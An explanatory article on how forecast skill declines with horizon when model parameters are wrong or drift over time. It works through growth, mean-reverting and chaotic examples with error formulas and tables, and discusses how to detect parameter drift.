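# How forecast skill falls with horizon when model parameters drift, and how to detect the drift

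## Forecast horizon, skill and drifting parameters

Forecast skill is the accuracy of a forecast compared with that of a simple reference, such as the long-run average of a quantity or its last observed value. Skill usually falls as the forecast horizon lengthens. The horizon, h, is the number of time steps between when a forecast is made and the time it predicts. A common problem in forecasting prices, epidemics, animal populations or the weather is that a model fitted to past data predicts the next step well and passes the usual checks, but fails at twenty or fifty steps. This can happen even when the model's equations are right, because the effect of a small error in an estimated parameter builds up over the horizon, and the parameter's true value may keep changing after the fit. This change is called parameter drift.

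### State, parameters and a running example

A dynamical model is a rule for calculating a system's next state from its present one. In the general form Dietze gives in *Prediction in ecology* (2017), the next state depends on the present state, outside drivers such as temperature, and a set of parameters, with an error term for whatever the rule misses. The state is what the model updates at each step, such as the size of a population, the number of people infected, or a price. The parameters are numbers in the rule, such as a birth rate, that modellers normally estimate once and hold constant while the model runs. Dietze points out that in most ecological forecasts the parameters are empirical estimates rather than physical constants, so they may change over time.

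A very small model makes the definitions concrete. Let y be the logarithm of some quantity, and let it rise at each step by a growth rate g plus a random shock:

y(t+1) = y(t) + g(t) + noise

The state is y and the only parameter is g. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05, so a typical shock moves the quantity itself by about 5%. g is fixed in the constant version of the example and changes by 0.001 per step in the drifting version, which adds up to 0.02, or two percentage points of growth, over twenty steps.

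The forecaster does not know g and estimates it as the average increase over the last W = 20 steps. The intermediate values cancel in that average, which leaves

ĝ = [y(T) − y(T−20)] / 20

The forecaster makes the forecast at time T, the forecast origin, using no later data. The forecast for h steps ahead is the last value plus h times the estimated rate, y(T) + hĝ. The level of g does not affect the forecast errors, because adding a constant to the rate at every step raises the outcome and the forecast equally.

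Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the constant version to the costs of 53 technologies. For example, the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, so g is roughly −0.1. Econometricians call this constant rate the "drift" of the series, and the lecture slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* call the estimator above the "drift method". The term can be confusing, because a random walk "with drift" has a constant g and therefore no parameter drift.

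The twenty-step stretch of data is a rolling window. Each time the forecaster re-estimates g, they add the newest observation and drop the oldest. An expanding window instead keeps every observation from the start of the record to the forecast origin.

### Fitting, residuals and forecast errors

Fitting a model means choosing parameter values that bring its predictions, usually made one step ahead, close to the recorded data. The difference left at each step is a residual. Most routine checks use residuals, but residuals are a poor guide to forecast accuracy at long horizons. The course slides *Forecasting in R* give two reasons: residuals come from the data used to fit the model, and they are one-step errors, whereas forecast errors come from unseen data and often from many steps ahead. A fitted value may not even be a forecast, because it can depend on later observations. In the running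 example, every fitted value inside the window uses ĝ, which depends on y(T), the last observation in the window.

A model can therefore have small residuals even when a parameter error damages its long-range forecasts. If the estimated rate is wrong by 0.01, each one-step prediction is off by 0.01, which is hard to notice among shocks of 0.05. Fifty steps ahead, the same error shifts the forecast by 0.5 on the log scale, a factor of about 1.65 in the quantity itself.

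A more honest check puts the forecaster back in the past. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, distinguish a fixed-origin test, which makes its forecasts from one date only, from a rolling-origin test, which moves the origin forward through the record and forecasts again from each new date. The rolling version yields many errors at the same horizon. Their average square is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE:

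MSFE(h) = average of [outcome at T+h − forecast for T+h]² over all origins T

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this design makes it easy to accidentally leak later information into an earlier forecast, because data from one test period enter the training set for the next.

A long-horizon forecast can be iterated or direct. An iterated forecast applies the one-step model repeatedly to its own output, which in the running example means adding ĝ to y(T) h times. A direct forecast uses a model fitted to the outcome h steps ahead; when h = 10, for example, the model could use the average past ten-step increase. The direct method doesn't feed its output back into the model, but it needs a separate fit for every horizon.

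### Skill and the skill horizon

An MSFE means little by itself, since some quantities are simply harder to forecast than others. Skill puts it beside the MSFE of a reference forecast:

skill(h) = 1 − MSFE(h) of the model / MSFE(h) of the reference

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the model is no better than the reference, and a negative value means it is worse. According to *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), existing ensembles of physical weather models routinely do much worse at long lead times than climatology, the long-run distribution of weather for the place and season.

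Measured skill depends a good deal on the reference forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues note that for a random walk with zero average growth, the last observed value (the "naïve" or "persistence" forecast) is in theory the best forecast, and any model that appears to beat it does so by luck. When average growth is not zero, the persistence forecast leaves it out entirely, so a model with even a rough estimate of g can show positive skill.

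Forecast error and skill need not move together. In the soil-moisture forecasts in *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026), the typical error of persistence rose thirteen-fold between one hour and one week ahead, and the model's error also grew steadily. But the model's skill over persistence rose from 13.6% at one hour to 27.4% at three hours, then fell to 1.2% at one week. The model's physical core was also refitted for each horizon, as in a direct forecast, and its best drainage coefficient rose from 0.05 at one hour to 0.60 at 24 hours. This rise is not evidence of parameter drift, because the coefficient varied with the length of the forecast over a single stretch of record, and nothing suggests that the soil had begun to drain differently.

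Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, summarised the decline in forecast quality as a single number, the ecological forecast horizon. This is the time at which the average quality of forecasts, which they call forecast proficiency, drops below the threshold for being useful. They avoided the word "skill" because meteorologists often tie it to mean squared error, and they wanted to allow any measure, including correlation. The threshold can be an arbitrary value in basic research, the performance of a simple statistical model, or a level that the users of the forecast have agreed on.

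Their term clashes with the ordinary meaning of "horizon" as the distance ahead. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) noticed this in *The ecological forecast limit revisited* and renamed the quantity the "forecast limit". Weather researchers use the term "forecast skill horizon". "Skill horizon" is the clearest short name for the longest horizon at which a forecast still beats its reference or stays within a stated error.

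A skill horizon depends on choices such as how much error to tolerate. Wesselkamp and colleagues forecast tree height in the city forest of Freiburg and set the tolerated error at one step in the forestry yield tables. The average forecast for Douglas fir exceeded that limit from the start. With a tolerance of two steps, three of the five species would have stayed within the limit until the end of the simulation.

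The forecast horizon also depends on the rule used to define it. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), on airborne particles, uses the longest of seven lead times with positive skill over persistence, while Petchey and colleagues use the time at which proficiency first falls too low. If skill turns negative at step three and positive again at step five, the two rules give different horizons.

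Averaging is a further difficulty because individual forecasts fail at different times. Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2024), in *Forecast error growth*, distinguish the time at which the average error crosses the threshold from the average time at which individual forecasts cross it. In a simulated population, Wesselkamp and colleagues found a limit of 22 generations from the average skill curve, but about 16 from the average of the individual limits. The one forecast they examined first lost its skill after 9 generations.

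### Changing series and changing parameters

Statisticians call a series non-stationary when its distribution depends on time. The running example is non-stationary even when g is constant, because the level climbs and the range of possible values widens as shocks accumulate. The rule that produces the next value, however, stays the same. *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters* (2011) gives other examples of harmless non-stationarity. A periodic series is, strictly speaking, non-stationary but very easy to forecast, as is a process that starts far from its long-run distribution and moves towards it in a regular way.

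When parameters are non-stationary, the rule itself changes. In the running example, if g is constant, the increases y(t+1) − y(t) scatter around a fixed average, so taking differences turns a trending series into a stationary one. If g drifts, the average increase moves too, and the differenced series is still non-stationary. It is hard to see how anyone could forecast such a series with no restriction on how the rule may change, because even a trend that seems established could reverse without contradicting the earlier data. Useful results need an assumption about the form of the change, for instance that it is slow or rare.

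Gradual drift is slow change in a parameter, like the 0.001 per step in the running example. A structural break is a sudden and lasting change, as when g jumps by 0.02 from one step to the next and stays there. A single freak observation is not a break, because the old parameter value still holds afterwards. The machine-learning term "sudden concept drift", which means an abrupt change in the distribution of the data, overlaps with "structural break". The difference between gradual drift and a break matters in practice because data from before a break reflect a rule that no longer applies, whereas under gradual drift all past data are somewhat out of date, the oldest most of all.

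### Horizon and model age

Horizon is how far ahead a forecast is made, and model age is the time since the model was last fitted. The two can vary independently. A model refitted this morning can forecast ten years ahead, and one fitted three years ago can still forecast tomorrow from today's data.

In the running example, suppose the forecaster last estimated g thirty steps ago and now makes a one-step forecast. The starting value y(T) is current and only one new shock can intervene, so errors have little time to grow over the horizon. The estimate of g, however, is at least thirty steps old, and under gradual drift the true g has moved by 0.03 since the fit. Parameter drift accumulates over the whole span from the fit to the target date, which is the estimate's age plus the horizon, while future shocks accumulate only over the horizon.

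In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) varied the age of models while keeping the prediction task the same. A model that predicted the next day's temperature, for example, still predicted one day ahead however old it was. The team trained four standard types of model on one year of data at a time, from 32 datasets on weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices, and tested each model after a random delay. Performance degraded with age in 91% of the 128 pairings of model type and dataset, even though the team had picked datasets without abrupt changes. This figure does not measure how much performance fell, and some models stayed accurate for years.

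*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) examined models trained jointly on many series and found that retraining them less often barely changed the accuracy of their point forecasts and occasionally improved it. Their probability forecasts got worse in several cases, so testing only the point forecasts can miss the harm. Retraining that only updates a model's parameters also cannot correct a poorly chosen form, and *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (2026) treats choosing a new form as a separate task.

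### Four sources of error

With the right equations and no outside drivers, the error of a forecast h steps ahead has four sources:

- The starting state may be wrong, because measurements are imperfect. The running example assumes that the forecaster observes y(T) exactly.
- Future noise strikes between the origin and the target date, and no estimate of g can remove it.
- The parameter estimate may be wrong at the origin, through chance in a short window or because the window contains out-of-date data.
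- The parameter may change later, between the origin and the target date.

Wrong equations add a further component, accumulated model error, which some weather papers confusingly call "drift".

The main source of forecast uncertainty depends on the system. Dietze observes that the atmosphere is unstable, so small errors in the starting state grow quickly and weather services spend heavily on measuring that state. In Dietze's sixteen-day forecast of carbon exchange in a Michigan forest, uncertainty about the starting state soon faded and unexplained process error dominated. That error mattered much less for the sixteen-day total because random errors partly cancel. A parameter error does not cancel, since the same wrong value enters every step, and Dietze compares it to a bias. More data will shrink this error if the true parameter is constant, but will not remove variation in the parameter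 itself.

One source of uncertainty can also mask another. Petchey and colleagues simulated a chaotic population and found that when the growth rate was very uncertain, the forecast horizon was short no matter how accurately they knew the starting population.

All of these errors contribute to the gap between forecast and outcome, so a single failed forecast is not enough to identify which of them caused it. Mathematical argument can separate them exactly, but only for a model whose assumptions hold. In a simulation, the researcher sets the drift and can check what a method recovers. In simulated consumer and resource populations, *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (2026) reports average errors of 1.6–2.7% for a model with time-varying parameters and 11–38% for one with fixed parameters. Such results show how much drift can matter, but not how often real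 parameters drift in that way.

Hindcasts, which are forecasts re-run on historical records, include the effects of real drift and real breaks. Farmer and Lafond's cost records contain several clear breaks, which their model ignores but their measured errors include. However, nobody knows the true parameters in such records, and an analyst who has already seen the outcome may let it influence the model. Operational forecasts avoid that influence because forecasters issue them before the outcome, but much else changes at the same time. The skill horizon of weather forecasts has lengthened over the decades with faster computers and better use of observations, so a change in operational skill is weak evidence about parameter drift until the analyst accounts for those other changes.

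## How error grows when the parameters are wrong but constant

Suppose a forecaster has the right equations but a slightly wrong value for one parameter, and the true value never changes. The wrong value adds a little error at every moment. Some systems shrink existing errors, some carry them forward unchanged, and some amplify them, so the effect of the same small mistake on forecasts can range from negligible to ruinous. Nicolis (2006), in *A unified approach to the dynamics of model errors*, counts uncertain parameters among the main limits on a forecasting model's skill.

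### The error equation

Orrell, Smith and colleagues (2001), in *Model error in weather forecasting*, wrote down an equation that keeps the creation of new error apart from the growth of old error. Their model is a differential equation, dx/dt = G(x). Here x is the list of all the state variables, and G is the rule that gives their rates of change. Let x̃ be the true state, expressed in the same variables. A perfect model, evaluated at the true state, would give the true rate of change. The shortfall of a real model is its tendency error, G_e:

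G_e = G(x̃) − dx̃/dt

The forecast error is e = x − x̃. Subtracting the true rate of change from the model's, then adding and subtracting G(x̃), gives

de/dt = [G(x̃ + e) − G(x̃)] + G_e

The bracket is the difference between the model's rates of change at the forecast state and at the true state. While e is small, a straight-line approximation J e can replace it. J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each rate of change responds to each state variable. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, compare this step to zooming in on a curve until it looks straight. The result is the linearised error equation:

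de/dt ≈ J e + G_e

The term J e is zero when the forecast is exactly right, but G_e is present from the first instant, even if the initial state is exact. *Model error and sequential data assimilation. A deterministic formulation* (Carrassi, Vannitsem and Nicolis, 2008) derives G_e for a model whose only fault is a wrong parameter. If the fitted value exceeds the true value by δ, G_e is approximately δ times the sensitivity of the rates of change to that parameter. In the running example, the growth rate does not depend on the level y, so J = 0 and the tendency error is δ.

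The equation has the solution

e(t) ≈ M(t,0) e(0) + ∫₀ᵗ M(t,s) G_e(s) ds

The propagator M(t,s) is a matrix that carries a small error from time s forward to time t. The first term is the initial error, e(0), after the system has stretched, shrunk or rotated it up to time t. The integral is the accumulated model error. At each moment s the model adds a small new error, G_e(s) ds, which M(t,s) also carries forward to time t.

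Orrell and colleagues used a simpler version that leaves out the propagator and adds up only the tendency errors, d(t) = ∫ G_e ds. They call d the "drift", although it doesn't involve changing parameters. Forecasters can calculate d from records by starting a short forecast from each observed state in turn and adding up the resulting errors as vectors. Orrell (2002) gives the fuller solution in a follow-up, *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, and points out that d is accurate for short times but later tends to be too small, because the propagator on average stretches errors. Both versions fail once the forecast is so far from the truth that the linear approximation no longer holds.

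### A parameter error of 0.1 in the Lorenz system

The Lorenz system of 1963 consists of three linked equations and is often used as a small test case for chaos. Orrell and colleagues set one of its parameters, r, to 28.0 in the "true" system and 28.1 in the model, an error of about 0.4%. Because r multiplies x in the equation for y, the model's error in the rate of change of y (the tendency error) is 0.1x, which changes sign whenever x does.

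The team started 500 forecasts from points scattered around the true state, each 0.01 away from it. When they measured the errors against a run of the model itself, as if the model were perfect, the ball of points stretched into an ellipse, but some forecasts stayed within 0.01. When they measured against the true system, the whole ellipse also moved away from the truth. Some forecasts were still within 0.01 of the truth at time 0.04, but none were by time 0.08.

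Chaos had little time to amplify errors. The system's largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average rate at which a tiny error grows exponentially, is about 0.9 per time unit according to Magri and colleagues. At that rate an error grows by only about 7% in 0.08 time units, though particular errors can grow much faster or shrink over so short a time. The parameter error mattered more here than the spread of starting points, and an ensemble that varied only the starting point no longer contained the truth.

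Could a better choice of starting point have compensated? Orrell and colleagues say that a forecast "shadows" the truth for as long as it stays within a chosen radius of it. Their shadow-drift law gives an approximate lower limit on that radius:

smallest expected radius ≈ ½ |d(t)|

In a system that does not stretch errors, model error might move a forecast two units to the right over some period. The forecast then stays closest to the truth if it starts one unit too far left and finishes one unit too far right. Real systems stretch errors in some directions and shrink them in others. The team showed that the average limit is still half of d if the system does not expand volumes overall and the accumulated error is unrelated to the directions of stretching. In tests on two versions of an eight-variable Lorenz model, the limit held to within 5%. Better measurements of the starting state therefore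 cannot keep a forecast close to the truth indefinitely if a parameter is wrong.

### Straight-line and square-root growth

If the tendency error G_e is steady, the accumulated error d grows in proportion to time. If G_e keeps changing direction, its contributions partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and d grows roughly as the square root of time.

Over a very short time G_e hardly changes, so the error from a wrong parameter is initially proportional to t and its mean square to t². Nicolis derived this short-time quadratic law in 2003. Carrassi and colleagues contrast it with the white-noise assumption common in weather forecasting, which treats model error as a new random disturbance at every instant, so that the mean square error grows in proportion to t. They also note that a wrong parameter can bias an initially unbiased forecast. Vannitsem and Toth (2002), in *Short-Term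 Dynamics of Model Errors*, tested the idea by using a wrong parameter in Lorenz's small 1984 atmospheric model. The results supported the main features of their theory, in which quadratic growth is the generic case, but the error also behaved in more complicated ways than their simplified equation predicted.

The quadratic phase can be brief. According to Carrassi and colleagues, its length depends on the Lyapunov exponent with the largest absolute value, which in most systems with friction is the most negative one. Magri and colleagues put that exponent at −14.6 for the 1963 Lorenz system, which suggests that the phase lasts about 1/14.6, or 0.07, time units. Error does not always grow at first. In *Dynamics of Prediction Errors*, Nicolis, Perdigao and Vannitsem (2009) studied small initial and parameter errors together and looked for the conditions under which the mean square error passes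 through a minimum.

Orrell and colleagues found that error grew with the square root of time in the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They measured error in total energy, which combines wind and temperature at all levels of the atmosphere, against the centre's own analysis, its best estimate of the state of the atmosphere. The average one-day forecast error was 315 units, and the error vectors of consecutive days were almost at right angles (the mean cosine of the angle was 0.081). By Pythagoras's theorem, three daily errors at right angles combine to 315 × √3, or about 546 units. The slight correlation between consecutive days raises this to about 574, whereas three identical daily errors would have added up to 945.

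For about the first three days, the calculated curve closely matched the average error of forecasts from five starting dates. The team concluded that model error was the main source of forecast error over that period. By the shadow-drift law, the model should stay within 45 units of the analysis, the typical size of the centre's ensemble perturbations, for only about four hours.

This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the analysis comes partly from the same model. Orrell and colleagues acknowledge that error curves alone cannot conclusively separate model error from initial error, since errors in the analysis can also produce non-exponential growth. Weather models also leave out small-scale processes, so the experiment does not show how much of the error came from wrong parameters.

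How fast errors appear to grow also depends on how they are measured. Earlier studies measured errors in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly the middle of the atmosphere. These errors doubled in 1.5 days or less, so chaos seemed to be the main cause of forecast error. Orrell argues that this measure is misleading because it leaves out errors in wind and temperature. Those errors later spread into the 500 hPa height, where they look like the rapid growth of a small initial error. In a simulated system with large and small scales of motion, the same method gave a doubling time of just under two days for the large-scale variables and more than three days for the small-scale ones.

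At longer horizons, forecast error depends more on whether the system shrinks or amplifies old errors than on how fast the model adds new ones. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (Gross, 2026) gives a simple bound in which the error after the next step is at most L times the present error, plus the new error from one step of the model. The system carries old errors forward unchanged if L is 1 (for example, in a growing quantity), shrinks them if L is below 1 (a mean-reverting series), and can amplify them if L is above 1 (a chaotic system).

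### A growing quantity

In the running example, L is 1. If the estimated growth rate is wrong by δ, the forecast is wrong by δ after one step, 2δ after two and δh after h. The noise adds to this, and the expected size of both can be calculated exactly. The outcome and the estimated rate are

y(T+h) = y(T) + hg + (sum of the h future shocks)

ĝ = g + (average of the W past shocks)

The forecast is y(T) + hĝ. Subtracting it from the outcome cancels both y(T) and g:

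forecast error = (sum of the h future shocks) − h × (average of the W past shocks)

Each shock has variance σ², so the sum of h independent shocks has variance hσ². The average of W shocks has variance σ²/W, and multiplying it by h multiplies its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

MSFE(h) = σ²(h + h²/W)

With σ = 0.05 and W = 20, the formula gives these values:

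| Horizon h | MSFE | Typical error (root of MSFE) | Share of MSFE due to the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.19 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 71% |

The typical error in the estimated rate is σ/√W, or 0.011. It adds a term to the expected squared forecast error that grows as h², while the term from future noise grows as h. The two terms are equal when the horizon h equals the window length W, and the estimation term is larger at longer horizons.

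If a user can tolerate a typical error of 0.2 on the log scale, the skill horizon is 10 steps. It would be 16 steps if the forecaster knew g exactly. Lengthening the window to W = 100 closes part of this gap, reducing the typical error at 50 steps from 0.66 to 0.43. As long as g is constant, an expanding window is best because it keeps all the old data. If g drifts, the formula needs another term. Farmer and Lafond tested a formula of this kind on their technology cost data.

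The model's skill again depends on the reference. The persistence forecast has an MSFE of σ²h + g²h², where g is the true growth rate. With g = 0.02, the model's skill against persistence rises from 0.09 at one step to 0.61 at fifty, even though the model's MSFE grows more than 160-fold. A reference that uses the true long-run growth rate has an MSFE of only σ²h, and the model's skill against it is −h/W, which falls from −0.05 at one step to −2.5 at fifty.

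### A mean-reverting series

Many quantities return to a long-run mean after a disturbance. Let z be the deviation from that mean, and suppose that 90% of it survives each step, apart from new noise. A forecaster who knows the mean but estimates the coefficient as 0.95 instead of 0.90 will expect deviations to fade too slowly. Starting one unit above the mean, the forecast for h steps ahead is 0.95^h, while the true expected value is 0.90^h. The error due to the wrong coefficient is the difference:

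error(h) = 0.95^h − 0.90^h

This is 0.05 at step 1 and 0.25 at step 10. It peaks at about 0.26 at step 13, then falls to 0.07 by step 50. The step-by-step form of the error equation explains the hump:

error(h+1) = 0.95 × error(h) + 0.05 × 0.90^h

The last term is the new error at each step, which is proportional to the true expected deviation. As that deviation fades, each step adds less error, and the factor 0.95 shrinks the error already there. Eventually both the forecast and the true expected value return to the mean.

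An error in the long-run mean does not fade in this way. Suppose the coefficient is correct but the forecaster's mean is 0.5 too high. The forecast error is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.90^h), which also starts at 0.05 but keeps rising towards 0.5:

| Horizon h | Error from the wrong coefficient | Error from the wrong mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
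| 50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The limit agrees with Gross's bound for stable systems, which is the one-step error divided by 1 − L, or 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. If the user can tolerate an error of that size, the forecast horizon is effectively infinite. A one-step forecast from this single starting point cannot show whether the coefficient or the mean is wrong. Forecasts from many starting points can, because the error from a wrong coefficient changes sign when the series starts below its mean, whereas the error from a wrong mean always has the same sign.

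A wrong coefficient can still give the model a short skill horizon, even though its effect on the forecast eventually disappears. Take the long-run mean as the reference forecast and average over the starting points that the series normally visits. The skill is then

skill(h) = 0.81^h − (0.95^h − 0.90^h)²

The first term is the skill of a model with the correct coefficient, which declines towards zero as future noise gradually replaces the information in the starting value. The second is the loss from using 0.95. At step 10, this loss reduces the skill from 0.12 to 0.06. From step 13 onwards the skill is slightly negative, so the skill horizon is 12 steps, whereas the correct model would always keep a small advantage over the mean. The skill later rises back towards zero as the forecast approaches the mean.

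### A chaotic system

Chaotic systems amplify small errors on average, whatever their source. Weather researchers often summarise this with an equation for the average size of the error, E, in place of the full vector e. Bednář and Kantz (2024), in *Analysis of model error in forecast errors of extended atmospheric Lorenz 05*, set out the main versions:

- Leith's law of 1978 is dE/dt = λE + β. The rate λ describes the growth of existing error, and β is the new error that the model adds per unit of time.
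- Lorenz's law of 1982 is dE/dt = λE(1 − E/E_lim). It leaves out model error but slows the growth as E approaches a ceiling, E_lim, where the forecast and the truth are no more alike than two randomly chosen states.
- Dalcher and Kalnay's law of 1987 combines the two, as dE/dt = (λE + β)(1 − E/E_lim).

Leith's version is the one-number counterpart of the linearised error equation, with λ in place of J and β in place of G_e. To solve it, add β/λ to the error. The sum E + β/λ grows at the pure exponential rate λ, so a forecast with a perfect start has the error

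E(t) = (β/λ)(e^(λt) − 1)

Setting E equal to E_lim and solving for t gives the horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(λE_lim/β + 1)

With λ = 0.4 per day, E_lim = 1 and β = 0.05 per day, the error is 0.06 after one day, 0.29 after three and 0.80 after five, and it reaches the limit after 5.5 days. Halving β to 0.025 extends the horizon to 7.1 days, and halving β again extends it to 8.7. Each halving adds less than ln(2)/λ, or about 1.7 days. For the growing quantity, by contrast, halving the rate error δ doubles the time δh takes to reach a given size.

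These horizons come from extending Leith's law to the ceiling, where it no longer describes the error well. They also mark the complete loss of information, but a forecast stops being useful earlier. Two unrelated weather states differ on average by √2 times the normal spread around the climatological mean, so a forecast does no better than that mean once its error passes 1/√2, or 71%, of E_lim. With the same numbers, Dalcher and Kalnay's law gives 6.9 days for that point, or 8.8 days if β is halved. The horizon depends on the law and the threshold, but a smaller β extends it only modestly in each case.

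Bednář and Kantz tested the laws in simulated atmospheres with 360 variables. They treated a system with two scales of motion as reality and forecast it from a perfect start with a model that contained only the larger scale. The error reached 71% of its ceiling in 9 days, compared with 24 days for a perfect model with a tiny initial error. When reality had three scales, the corresponding times were 4 and 18 days. Adding a realistic initial error to the imperfect model made little further difference. In these experiments the model's equations were wrong, not just a parameter. The missing motions fluctuated so fast that successive model errors became uncorrelated within a few steps and d grew more slowly than linearly with time, as it had in the European centre's model.

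The fitted value of λ depends on the growth law used. For the same two-scale experiment, Bednář and Kantz obtained 0.17 per day from Leith's law and 0.27 from Dalcher and Kalnay's. A positive fitted β does not prove that the model is faulty. When Bednář and Kantz fitted Dalcher and Kalnay's law to runs with a perfect model, β should have been zero, but it was 0.05 with two scales and 0.17 with three, because small-scale errors grew quickly and spread to larger scales.

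A close fit to past data does not guarantee a long forecast horizon. Gross derives a similar logarithmic formula in which the horizon lengthens as the one-step training error shrinks, but it applies only if the model can represent the true equations reasonably well. Gross also fitted a purely linear model, using 150 past values of each variable, to a nonlinear chaotic system. The model's training error was about one ten-millionth, but its forecast horizon was close to zero.

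The parameters are constant in all of these examples, yet the error in the growing quantity exceeds 0.2 after 10 steps, the mean-reverting model loses its skill after 12, and the chaotic forecast fails within about a week. A fall in skill with horizon is therefore not, by itself, evidence of parameter drift. A more informative test holds the horizon fixed and tracks the error as the estimates get older. In the running example with constant g, the MSFE at horizon h is σ²(h + h²/W) whether the forecaster estimated the rate just now or thirty steps ago, because the shocks in the estimation window are independent of future shocks in both cases. If the error at a fixed horizon grows as the estimates get older, something other than a constant parameter error must be the cause.

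## What changes when the parameters keep moving

Parameter drift makes forecasts worse as the estimates age, and it makes errors grow faster with the horizon than they would with constant parameters. Part of the extra error, the lag error, is already present at the forecast origin because the estimate averages over a past window and so lags behind the parameter's current value. The rest, the later movement, builds up after the origin as the parameter keeps changing.

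*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty about a fixed parameter tends to dominate at long horizons. Drift adds a difficulty that more data may not solve, because observations made before the forecast origin cannot reveal a chance change that happens after it.

### A growth rate that rises steadily

Suppose the growth rate g in the running example rises by v at each step, and take its present value to be the rate behind the latest observed increase. The W rates in the window are then 0, 1, 2, … and W − 1 steps old, so their average is v(W − 1)/2 below the present rate. The forecast repeats this shortfall h times:

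lag error = v h (W − 1)/2

Over the next h steps, the true rate exceeds its present value by v, then 2v, and so on up to hv. Adding these up gives

later movement = v h (h + 1)/2

The total bias, meaning the average amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast, is the sum of the two:

bias = v h (W + h)/2

There is a shortcut to the same result. The middle of the window and the middle of the forecast period are (W + h)/2 steps apart, so the average rate differs by v(W + h)/2 between them, and the forecast carries that difference for h steps. The square of the bias adds to the MSFE for a constant rate:

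MSFE(h) = σ²(h + h²/W) + [v h (W + h)/2]²

With σ = 0.05, W = 20 and v = 0.001, the results are as follows.

| Horizon h | Lag error | Later movement | Total bias | Typical error, constant g | Typical error, rising g | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0095 | 0.001 | 0.0105 | 0.0512 | 0.0523 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.150 | 0.194 | 0.245 | 26% |
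| 20 | 0.190 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 0.316 | 0.510 | 61% |
| 40 | 0.380 | 0.820 | 1.200 | 0.548 | 1.319 | 141% |

This is why one-step checks show no obvious problem. One step ahead, drift raises the typical error by 2%, which is less than the uncertainty of about 7% in an estimate of that error from 100 independent forecasts. The same drift raises the error by 61% at twenty steps and by 141% at forty. For a user who tolerates a typical error of 0.2, drift in g shortens the usable horizon from 10 steps to 7.

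The table assumes that the forecaster has just re-estimated *g*. If the estimate is *a* steps old, the true rate has risen by a further *va* since the fit, which adds *vah* to the bias. For an estimate thirty steps old, the typical error is 27% above its constant-*g* value one step ahead and more than three times its constant-*g* value twenty steps ahead. Refitting removes this extra bias, but not the bias from the lag within the window or from drift after the refit.

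The direction of drift doesn't affect the size of the model's errors, but it can determine whether the model has any skill. Suppose the growth rate g is now 0.02. If g is rising by 0.001 per step, the model beats the persistence forecast at every horizon, because persistence leaves out growth. If g is falling at the same speed, total growth over the next forty steps is almost zero, so the persistence forecast does very well and the model's skill horizon is only 5 steps.

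Drift also changes how fast the error grows with the horizon. With a constant parameter error, the MSFE of a growing quantity rises no faster than the square of the horizon. If g instead has a steady trend, the growth of the MSFE approaches the fourth power of the horizon once h is much longer than W. Farmer and Lafond remark that one can easily construct processes with a varying growth rate whose squared errors grow faster than the square of the horizon.

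Similarly, in continuous time, the bias from a constant parameter error at first grows in proportion to time. If the forecaster starts with the right value and the parameter then drifts at a steady rate, the bias at first grows with the square of time, so it is harder to notice early on but grows faster later.

### A growth rate that wanders

A parameter may move up and down at random instead of following a steady trend. Suppose g follows a random walk, changing at each step by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance q. Statisticians call this version of the running example a local linear trend model. *The SSM Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistical software SAS, describes it as a model in which both the level and the slope of a curve change with time.

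Each change in g after the origin affects every later step up to the target date. The earliest one counts h times in the outcome and the last counts once. Because the changes are independent, their variances add:

later movement = q(1² + 2² + … + h²) = q h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6

For the lag, consider the latest change in g inside the window. Only one of the W rates in the average includes it, so the average misses a share (W − 1)/W of the change. It misses (W − 2)/W of the change before, and so on. Squaring these shares, adding them and multiplying by h² for the forecast gives

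lag error = h² q (W − 1)(2W − 1)/(6W)

Both add to the MSFE and are in squared units. With q = 0.00002, g typically moves by 0.02 over twenty steps, which makes the wandering rate comparable with the steady trend.

| Horizon h | MSFE, constant g | Added by lag | Added by later movement | Typical error | Increase over constant g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.053 | 3% |
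| 10 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.240 | 24% |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.455 | 44% |
| 40 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 0.443 | 0.970 | 77% |

The later movement grows roughly as the cube of the horizon, so doubling h from 20 to 40 multiplies it by almost eight, while the lag term quadruples. Re-estimating g at the origin cannot reduce it, so even a forecaster who knew the present growth rate exactly would have a typical error of 0.74 at forty steps, compared with 0.32 if g stayed constant.

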